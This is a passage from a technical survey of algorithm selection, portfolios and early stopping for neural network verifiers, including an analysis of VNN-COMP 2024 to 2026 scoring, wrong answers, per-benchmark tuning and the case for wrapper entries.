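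Sorting the subproblems saved only 42 seconds in total in 2021 but 11% of the score in 2022. Scott notes that all but two of the benchmarks contained only local robustness queries, which Goose does not split, so there were few subproblems to sort.

In 2021 Goose scored slightly better than a perfect choice among the 13 competition tools for each query, so some of its own components must have been faster than every entrant on some queries. A perfect choice among Goose and the 13 tools would have scored 42,764, which suggests that a version of Goose that could call α,β-CROWN would be worth testing.

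In 2022, Goose closed about 42% of the gap between α,β-CROWN and perfect selection. The perfect-selection score may be too high, however, because Scott's list of tools includes CGDTest, which König and colleagues excluded for its many wrong answers. If those answers counted as solved, the true gap is smaller.

Goose is also hard to compare with current tools. Both tests used competition results that are now at least four years old, and the Goose Project website still describes the tool as "upcoming". Scott adds that Goose struggles with very large networks.

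### Choosing among Gurobi configurations

Kareem tried a narrower choice among four configurations of Gurobi, the default and three tuned settings. König runs the same four in parallel for MIPVerify.

The queries were 10,000 digit images on the provably robust network with 500 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.1 and with a cutoff of 9,600 seconds. AutoFolio had 48 hours to find the best settings for a selector, and Kareem tested it by cross-validation, training on 9,000 queries and testing on the other 1,000, ten times over. These were the results, with PAR10 scores that include the time for computing features unless the table says otherwise:

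| Features available to AutoFolio | PAR10 (s) | Closed gap | Solved, but not by single best | Not solved, but solved by single best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX features | 16,610 | −0.08 | 8 | 23 |
| CPLEX features, time for computing them ignored | 16,598 | −0.07 | 8 | 22 |
| CPLEX features without constants and duplicates | 16,503 | −0.01 | 5 | 8 |
| SCIP features | 16,554 | −0.04 | 12 | 22 |
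| The true running times | 14,841 | 0.99 | 154 | 1 |

The single best configuration scored 16,483 seconds and the virtual best solver 14,831. Every realistic selector did slightly worse than always using the single best configuration. Ignoring the time spent computing features made almost no difference, so that time does not explain the result. In the last row, Kareem gave AutoFolio the answer to check that the software worked, and it did.

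AutoFolio picked the fastest configuration for only 29% to 32% of the queries. Always picking the configuration that was most often the fastest would have been right for 33%.

#### How much there was to win

The virtual best solver was only 10% better than the single best, but this understates the possible gain. All four configurations failed on about 1,496 of the 10,000 queries, and each of these queries adds 96,000 seconds to both solvers' sums. Without them, the single best scores roughly 2,490 seconds and the virtual best roughly 550, a ratio of 4.5. The closed gap is the same with or without these queries.

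Counting queries gives a clearer picture. The following numbers of timeouts come from Kareem's tables and, in the last two rows, from König's study of the same network:

| Method | CPU time allowed per query (s) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Default configuration | 9,600 | 2,658 |
| Single best configuration | 9,600 | 1,650 |
| Perfect choice for each query | 9,600 | 1,496 |
| Default configuration, longer limit | 38,400 | 1,766 |
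| Parallel portfolio of all four | 38,400 | 1,496 |

Perfect selection would have solved 154 (1.8%) more queries than the single best configuration, which itself solved 1,008 more than the default. The single best configuration also solved 116 more queries than the default did with four times the CPU time. This suggests that most of the benefit of König's portfolio came from one well-tuned member. However, König had found no single configuration that significantly lowered the mean CPU time. Running the best configuration alone for the full 38,400 seconds would show whether it accounts for most of the portfolio's benefit.

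Kareem suggests that the MIP features were not informative enough or that the four configurations were too similar. A third possibility would explain why the portfolio succeeded where the selector failed. A small change to a MIP solver's settings can send its search down a different path and change its running time almost at random. Configurations then behave like the identical copies in Cameron and colleagues' extreme case, where racing the copies saves time but choosing among them does not. Running each configuration several times with different seeds would separate this randomness from real differences between configurations.

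Kareem could also test selection on only one network, because the running times for the second were incomplete, and on only one verifier. The best verifier for a query might be easier to predict than the best settings for a single verifier.

#### Features made for the application

One experiment in Scott's thesis, titled "Network Evaluation", indicates how much difference better features can make. Its queries concern computer networks, not neural networks. They come from Microsoft's SecGuru tool and check whether firewall and router rules have certain properties. Scott trained MachSMT, the selector for SMT solvers, on 5,000 of these queries and tested it on another 5,000, with a choice of three solvers.

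With its usual features, MachSMT had a PAR2 score 42.5% lower than that of the best single solver, Bitwuzla. When Scott added a few facts about each query, such as whether it concerned a firewall or a router, how many rules allowed traffic, and how wide the range of addresses was, the improvement rose to 77.3%. These facts describe the original question, while MachSMT's usual features describe the formula it is translated into.

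Kareem's MIP features have the same weakness because they describe the encoding, where undecided ReLUs appear only as binary variables among many other statistics. The features König uses for branch-and-bound verifiers are closer to the original question, but König leaves their use in algorithm selection to future work.

### Predicting the answer

Kareem's features were better at predicting a query's answer than its running time. A random forest with the SCIP features correctly predicted sat or unsat for 98.3% of the test queries, after Kareem removed those on which the default configuration timed out.

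The baseline for this number is 88.6%, the accuracy of always answering "unsat", because the data contained 6,505 unsat queries and only 837 sat ones. The SCIP features clearly beat this baseline, but the CPLEX features, at 91.5%, barely did. The most useful features included the number of solutions that SCIP had already found at the first search node and the value of the best one. In MIPVerify's encoding, a solution is a violation, so on some sat queries the forest's input already contained the answer.

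Leaving out queries that time out also makes the task easier than it is in practice, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will be. With "timeout" as a third possible prediction, accuracy fell to 85.4%. On the second network, where about 70% of the solved queries were sat, the forest was right for about 95% of them.

A prediction cannot replace a verifier because it does not prove anything. Kareem considers not running a verifier on queries where the forest is very confident, but points out that this would make the method unsound. The predictions could still give a quick estimate of how robust a network is.

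A safer use of prediction is to decide which queries to run first. König wanted to find the most robust of several networks without verifying every image on each of them. For each image, König calculated the difference between the network's two highest scores, which takes a single run of the network. The distribution of this difference differed significantly between sat and unsat queries. König's method starts with the images most likely to have a violation and drops a network once it falls behind the others. This reduced the total running time 108-fold for a set of MNIST networks and 42-fold for a set of CIFAR networks. A misleading score difference may waste time or cause the method to drop a good network too early, but it never leads to a false proof.

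### Choices inside a single verifier

A verifier that splits a query into many parts can also make a new choice for each part. Charon, which Anderson and colleagues presented in 2019, alternates between searching for a violation with gradients and trying to prove the property by set propagation. If neither works, it splits the set of inputs and repeats both steps on each piece. For each piece, a learned rule decides whether to use intervals or the more precise but slower zonotopes, how many such shapes to combine, and where to split if the proof fails. The rule takes into account factors that include how close the gradient search has come to a violation and how large the piece is. Anderson and colleagues fitted the rule's parameters on training queries with Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes SMAC.

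Unlike in Goose's approach, a wrong choice here affects only one piece of the query rather than the whole run. Precise shapes are unnecessary for a piece that intervals can prove safe, but a selector for whole queries cannot choose intervals for that piece alone.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes Oliva, a verifier that first explores the branches that seem most likely to contain a violation. Goose also sorts its subproblems to find violations sooner, but Oliva updates the order throughout the search as it gets more information about each branch. Poor estimates can trap the search in the wrong part of the tree, so a second version uses simulated annealing to sometimes explore branches that seem less likely to contain a violation. As with Goose, a better order mainly helps on sat queries.

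### Stopping hopeless runs early

Queries that time out use most of the computing time in many experiments and produce no verification result. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) therefore predict during each run whether it will time out, and stop it early if so. König's thesis describes the method in detail.

Every ten seconds, a random forest uses the query's features to estimate the probability that the verifier will still be unfinished at the 600-second cutoff. If the estimate exceeds 99%, the run ends with no answer. Some features are fixed from the start, such as the number of undecided ReLUs and the first lower bound. Others change during the search, including the number of branches, the share of them already verified, the depth of the tree and the time the latest GPU batch took. Each ten-second checkpoint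 has its own forest, because the same number of open branches means something different after 20 seconds than after 500.

The tests covered α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and OVAL-BaB on up to eleven sets of image queries. On average, the method identified 85% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the queries that the verifier would have solved after the first checkpoint. It used 36% of the original running time.

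For α,β-CROWN, the published figures for all eleven sets add up as follows:

| | Without early stopping | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 325.8 | 71.7 |
| Queries solved, of 7,519 | 5,785 | 5,767 |

The verifier lost 18 queries, or 0.3%, and saved 78% of its time. Ten of the 18 came from one convolutional network on which α,β-CROWN had timed out only once in 980 queries, so the forests had almost no timeouts to learn from. VeriNet lost a larger share on one VNN-COMP set, 8 of 176 solved queries.

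The threshold of 99% is adjustable. A lower one would stop hopeless runs sooner but lose more queries.

The savings don't include the computation used for training. The forests learn from runs that finished or reached the cutoff, and König trained them on four fifths of the queries in each set. The savings can easily make up for that computation when someone has 10,000 images to check on one network, but not when they have 50. König also simulated the early stops on recorded runs instead of interrupting the verifiers.

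A shorter fixed time limit would be a simpler way to save time, but König compares early stopping only with the full 600-second limit. When König and colleagues cut β-CROWN's limit from an hour to 77 seconds, it still solved almost all the MNIST queries it had solved before, so a short limit may achieve much of the same saving on easy query sets. It would do worse on harder ones. On one fully connected digit classifier, α,β-CROWN took about 67 seconds on average for the queries it solved, so a one-minute limit would have lost many of them. Early stopping lost none and still saved 30% of the time.

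Early stopping alone settles no additional queries, but it frees time for another verifier. A combined tool could start with α,β-CROWN and switch to a different verifier once the forest predicts a timeout. This may be easier than ordinary selection, because the forest only has to predict from one verifier's progress whether it will time out, not how long each of the others would take.

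## How competition entries combine methods

Most entries in VNN-COMP combine several methods in one program. A typical entry attacks the network first, then computes bounds with a fast method, and starts a slow search only if both fail. Its developers choose the order and settings by hand, often separately for each set of queries. This leaves little for an outside selector to add. In 2026, using the best entry for each set of queries would have settled 2.5% more queries than using the overall winner throughout, and nearly all of that gain comes from one tool's answers on one set.

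### Benchmarks, scores and machines

Participants propose and vote on benchmarks, which are sets of related queries, each with its own time limit. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the extended track had six with 245. The smallest regular benchmark had 12 queries about safety certificates for control systems, and the largest, safeNLP, had 1,080 about networks that classify sentences. A benchmark's time limits are supposed to total at most six hours, but Ladner and colleagues list 15 hours for one benchmark and 11.5 for another.

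A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. To rank the tools, the organisers divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100, so all benchmarks count equally. One query is therefore worth 8.3 points of the final score on the smallest benchmark but only 0.09 on safeNLP. Negative points on a benchmark count as zero, so wrong answers on one benchmark cannot lower a tool's score on another.

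Earlier competitions also rewarded speed, but the organisers dropped the time bonus in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) and have not brought it back. Any correct answer within the time limit now earns the same points, which removes one of the main benefits of racing verifiers. For example, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both settled all 186 queries of the 2026 collision-avoidance benchmark, ACAS Xu. PyRAT was slightly faster on each of the first ten queries, while on one harder query α,β-CROWN took 3.9 seconds and PyRAT 25.4. Racing the two would have saved time on both kinds of query but earned no extra points.

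Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost about the same:

- 8 virtual processor cores and a GPU with 16 GB of memory
- 32 cores and a newer GPU with 24 GB
- 64 cores and no GPU

An entry that runs several methods in parallel has to fit them all on one machine, so the scores compare tools at roughly equal cost. Ten of the 13 entries in 2026 used the 32-core machine with the newer GPU. One of them was PyRAT, which had used the machine without a GPU in the two previous years.

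The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time by running it on tiny networks, and allow for this in the time limits. Start-up took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds in 2026. This correction would help a program that calls several verifiers in turn less than it helps a single verifier. If the first verifier answers the tiny queries, the measurement covers only that verifier's start-up time. Loading the others would use up part of the time limit, which is only 20 seconds per query in safeNLP.

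### Schedules, races and rules written by hand

The developers' descriptions of their tools, which the organisers reprint in each report, show three ways of combining methods within an entry. The table gives the final places and the main mechanism:

| Entry | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | How it combines methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 | Schedule of attack, bounds and branch and bound; MIP solver for smaller networks |
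| vibecheck | – | – | 2 | Bounds, zonotopes, star sets, MIP and branch and bound in one program |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 3 | Rule that picks what to split by the size of the network |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 4 | One search that joins SAT-style clause learning with bounds |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 | Schedule from random inputs to exact analysis, with a different start for each benchmark |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 6 | One loop that splits inputs and neurons and narrows the set of unsafe inputs |
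| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 | Several levels of approximation on top of exact star sets |
| Marabou | 3 | – | – | One strategy for nearly all queries, with each query split among the cores |

None of the descriptions mentions a selector trained on running times.

#### Schedules

NNV has the most explicit schedule. It first tests a fixed number of inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it computes a loose approximation of the reachable outputs, then a tighter one, and finally the exact set, stopping as soon as one of them proves the property. On the ACAS Xu queries in 2026, NNV took between 7.2 and 8.3 seconds for nearly every violation it found, which fits a first stage of constant length. Most of its proofs took about 20 seconds or more.

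α,β-CROWN also attacks the network and computes quick bounds before it splits anything. Among the first 100 ACAS Xu queries, it settled every sat query in less than half a second, while unsat queries usually took between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds.

A simple calculation shows when it pays to put an attack first. Suppose the attack takes t seconds and settles a share p of the queries, and the search that follows takes T seconds whatever the answer. The attack changes the average time from T to

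t + (1 − p) · T

which is an improvement if p is greater than t/T. With an attack of 0.3 seconds and a search of 2 seconds, the attack has to settle more than 15% of the queries. About 25% of the ACAS Xu queries are sat, and nearly all of them fall to a quick attack. On a benchmark without violations, the attack only costs time, but 0.3 seconds rarely decides whether a run meets its limit.

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple in 2026 as a deliberately minimal baseline that uses only the faster stages. It runs projected gradient descent, then the straight-line bounds of CROWN, then the same bounds with optimised slopes, and leaves the query unsolved if none of these settles it. It never splits a problem, yet it settled 1,551 of the 3,373 regular queries, or 46%. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Splitting, the computationally intensive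 last stage of the leading tools, therefore matters mostly for proofs.

The results of the low-compute stages also depend on how the proposers picked the queries. SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 queries on a malware benchmark. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, it found all 33 violations that α,β-CROWN found, but it proved none of the queries. This was expected, because the proposers had removed every query that plain CROWN can prove (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

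#### A race

Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, is the only 2026 entry described as racing two methods against each other. It runs an attack and a branch-and-bound search with interval bounds in parallel, and both use the GPU except on very small networks.

A late bug in Agate's code for writing out violations made them invalid. The organisers counted 955 of its answers as wrong, and it finished last with a score of zero despite 254 correct proofs. Evaluating each violation once before reporting it would have caught the bug.

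#### Selection rules

Some entries choose their method from the type or size of the network. PyRAT splits the input ranges on small networks and the states of ReLUs on larger ones. α,β-CROWN passes smaller networks to a MIP solver after tightening the bounds itself, and it has a separate branching method, GenBaB, for networks with other nonlinear functions. Developers write these rules by hand, whereas a selector like SATzilla learns how to choose from data. The rules need only one or two features, such as the number of neurons and the types of layer, which take almost no time to compute.

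Otherwise, the leading tools combine methods more by cooperation than by selection. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude combinations of ReLU states. One of its methods derives them from subproblems that the search has already proved safe, much as a SAT solver learns clauses from contradictions. NeuralSAT combines clause learning with a bounding procedure that checks whether the ReLU states proposed so far still allow a violation. An outside selector can choose between two tools but cannot make one use the constraints that the other has found.

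### Settings for each benchmark

The rules also let developers choose a configuration for each benchmark, which amounts to a selector whose only feature is the benchmark's name. Participants see the benchmarks in advance and fix their parameters before the organisers publish the final queries, so they know the networks and the type of property but not the exact images. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the benchmark vote for 29 May and the final scripts for 30 June, which left about a month for tuning.

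Teams use this freedom to different degrees. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and asks people to use the main version for everything except reproducing the competition results. NNV's developers adapt their schedule to each benchmark. According to PyRAT's 2025 description, the kind of set PyRAT propagates can depend on the benchmark. Agate's only adjustment was to use smaller GPU batches on benchmarks with large networks.

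NeuralSAT's developers say that it runs on all benchmarks without any tuning. In 2025 it settled 2,437 regular queries, 95% as many as α,β-CROWN's 2,575. In 2026 the figure was 83%, partly because of the failed checks described below. The two tools also use different algorithms, so the difference in their results doesn't measure the effect of tuning alone. Running α,β-CROWN with one fixed configuration on all 24 benchmarks would measure that effect.

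In 2024, Marabou's developers described using the same strategy on every benchmark except one, a set of vision transformers (image classifiers built from attention layers). On that benchmark, Marabou computed bounds and then passed the query to Gurobi. The α,β-CROWN team found this method unsound, because Gurobi could report no violation on queries where the developers expected one. A method that a tool uses on only one benchmark, or rarely chooses from a portfolio, gets less testing than the tool's main algorithm.

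The rules sections of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports set no limit on tuning. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues both list two ideas for future competitions: less tuning, and a mode in which tools process queries in batches. Each run of an entry now gets one network, one property and one time limit. A batch mode would let a tool learn from the first queries of a benchmark which method to use on the rest, as MedleySolver does for SMT. This could replace some of the developers' tuning with automatic selection that also works on networks the developers have never seen.

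### Wrong answers and changing checks

The score for a wrong answer has stayed the same since 2024, but the organisers have twice changed how they decide which answers are wrong. In 2025 they discovered that the same violating input could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the two machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the whole competition twice, once requiring an exact violation and once tolerating an error of up to 0.000001. The official ranking uses the exact version. The choice affected some tools a great deal:

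| Answers counted as wrong, regular track 2025 | Exact check | With small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

SoundnessBench is a benchmark designed to catch unsound tools. Every query in its 2025 version has a violation that attacks struggle to find. CORA answered "holds" on 18 of them and earned 180 points under the exact check, but lost 2,700 under the tolerant one. SobolBox samples inputs, optimises around the extreme outputs and answers "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as confident but unsound, so a portfolio that included SobolBox could no longer guarantee that its "holds" answers were correct.

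NeuralSAT seems to have lost the most from the 2026 check, which tolerates small errors only in the output. On safeNLP, the organisers accepted 573 of its violations and penalised 86 other answers. The total of 659 is close to the benchmark's 662 violations, so most of the 86 were probably correct "violated" answers with an invalid input. The two reports also list the same version of NeuralSAT, which had no wrong answers on safeNLP in 2025. The penalties lowered its safeNLP score from 9,630 points to −3,270 and moved it out of third place overall. If those 86 runs had timed out instead, its total score would have been 1,814.7, just above PyRAT's 1,813.6.

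Replaying each violation in the organisers' reference software before reporting it would have limited the loss to 10 points per query.

Contradictory answers can still both earn points in 2026. One benchmark in the extended track has 50 queries about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them, while vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 violations. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one query received both answers. The organisers credited all of these results, presumably because the violation was within the tolerance for outputs. Anyone who calculates a virtual best solver from these results would count such a query as solved without knowing which answer is correct.

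### Picking the best tool for each benchmark

α,β-CROWN's 3,164 correct answers in the regular track of 2026 left at most 209 queries for a combination to add. One can calculate a minimum total for a combination from the tables that Ladner and colleagues published, by taking the tool with the most correct answers on each benchmark and adding up those answers. The table lists the benchmarks that matter most for this sum and combines the other 16:

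| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | Best of the 11 other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 200 (ACT) |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 140 (Bright) |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 59 | 53 | 27 (NeuralSAT) |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 137 (NeuralSAT) |
| Certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 20 (NeuralSAT) |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 (PyRAT) |
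| Computer systems | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 (PyRAT) |
| CORA | 180 | 152 | 152 | 151 (NeuralSAT) |
| Other 16 benchmarks | 2,234 | 2,225 | 2,217 | 2,082 |
| Total | 3,373 | 3,164 | 3,108 | 2,921 |

Choosing the best tool in each row settles 3,242 queries, 78 (2.5%) more than α,β-CROWN alone. Choosing the same way among the 11 other tools would settle only 2,921, fewer than either of the two leaders alone.

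The 3,242 queries are a lower bound on the number the virtual best solver would solve, since it could also switch tools within a benchmark. It could solve at most 131 more, 112 of them in the CIFAR-100, CORA, certified training and TinyImageNet benchmarks. Using one tool for proofs and another for violations within each benchmark would not help. Excluding SobolBox's unsound answers, the most proofs and the most violations that any tool achieved on a benchmark never add up to more than the best single tool's total.

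No other tool matched α,β-CROWN's total on the certified-training benchmark, although the benchmark should have favoured the others. Its 60 queries come from networks trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen chose them by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on each, and included 18 that it had failed to finish within 1,000 seconds. A tool with different strengths had a good chance to do better on such queries. Some tools may still have settled individual queries that α,β-CROWN missed.

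#### The benchmarks that the winner lost

α,β-CROWN had the best or joint best score on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks and on all six in the extended track, where it settled every query. It lost two benchmarks to vibecheck. On TinyImageNet, the difference was a single violation. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN settled six more queries than vibecheck but also gave one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, so it earned 440 points against 530. A rule that picks the tool with the best score, instead of the most correct answers, would therefore settle 3,236 queries.

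The third loss, to ACT on the vision transformers, makes up 77 of the 78 queries gained. ACT is a testing and verification framework from the University of New South Wales. It answered "holds" on all 200 queries of this benchmark, while no other tool proved more than 123. The answers may all be right, since no tool found a violation. But there are reasons to check them before relying on them:

- The proposers removed queries on which a strong attack found a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.
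- ACT did poorly on other image classifiers, settling 49 of 200 CIFAR-100 queries and 6 of 180 on the CORA benchmark.
- The organisers counted ten of its answers on two other benchmarks as wrong.
- Marabou had its soundness problem on the same type of network in 2024.

Without ACT's answers on this benchmark, the best tool for each benchmark would settle one more query than α,β-CROWN.

The 2025 results follow the same pattern. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 regular queries, and choosing the best tool for each benchmark would have settled 2,637 under the exact check. Of the 62 additional queries, 61 come from NNV on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. NNV answered "holds" on 190 of that benchmark's 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN found violations for 29, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. Under the tolerant check, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. NNV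 includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these answers. The remaining query comes from PyRAT, on a benchmark where the organisers counted two of PyRAT's answers as wrong under the tolerant check.

In both years, nearly all the apparent gain comes from one tool's unconfirmed or contradicted proofs. But as in the 2022 competition, developers had tuned their tools for known networks, so a user with default settings might gain more.

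### Entries that wrap other teams' tools

The rules sections of the three reports contain no clause about portfolios or using another team's verifier. Entries already share a lot of code. SuperSimple gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, the library the α,β-CROWN team developed, and several tools call Gurobi.

A wrapper that ran ACT on the vision transformers and α,β-CROWN on everything else would have won in 2026, scoring 2,382.5 compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN alone. It would have needed only one line of code to check the benchmark, and both tools ran on the same type of machine. Adding vibecheck for the two benchmarks that vibecheck won would have raised the score to the maximum of 2,400.

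The worry about portfolios in competitions is that one can win while the people who wrote its components get no credit and have less reason to write new ones. The SAT competition responded to this problem by barring portfolios for several years after 2011 and then giving them a special track.

SV-COMP, the software verification competition, admits combined tools such as CPV. There is a good argument for combining tools in software verification, because nearly every verifier solves some problems that no other tool can, so a combination can solve more problems than any of its components. Separate programs called validators check the witnesses that verifiers produce, which reduces the risk that a combined tool inherits an undetected error. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes an evaluation of verifiers and validators, including three verifiers and one validator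 for a new input format.

The argument for admitting wrappers is weaker in neural network verification as long as one tool, α,β-CROWN, solves almost every query that the others do, because a wrapper would mostly run that tool. But a ban on all portfolios would be hard to define, because it would have to distinguish wrappers from the schedules and selection rules inside nearly every leading entry. A special track, as in the SAT competition, would avoid this problem and show how much selection gains on the same queries and machines. The organisers would need a way to check "holds" (unsat) answers before that result could mean much. The 2025 and 2026 reports both list mandatory proofs for these answers as a long-term goal.

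A ban on wrapping might also matter less now that other people's methods are easier to rebuild. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, a MIP solver, CROWN-style optimised slopes and a GPU-based branch-and-bound search. In its first competition it settled 3,108 regular queries, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and none of its answers counted as wrong.
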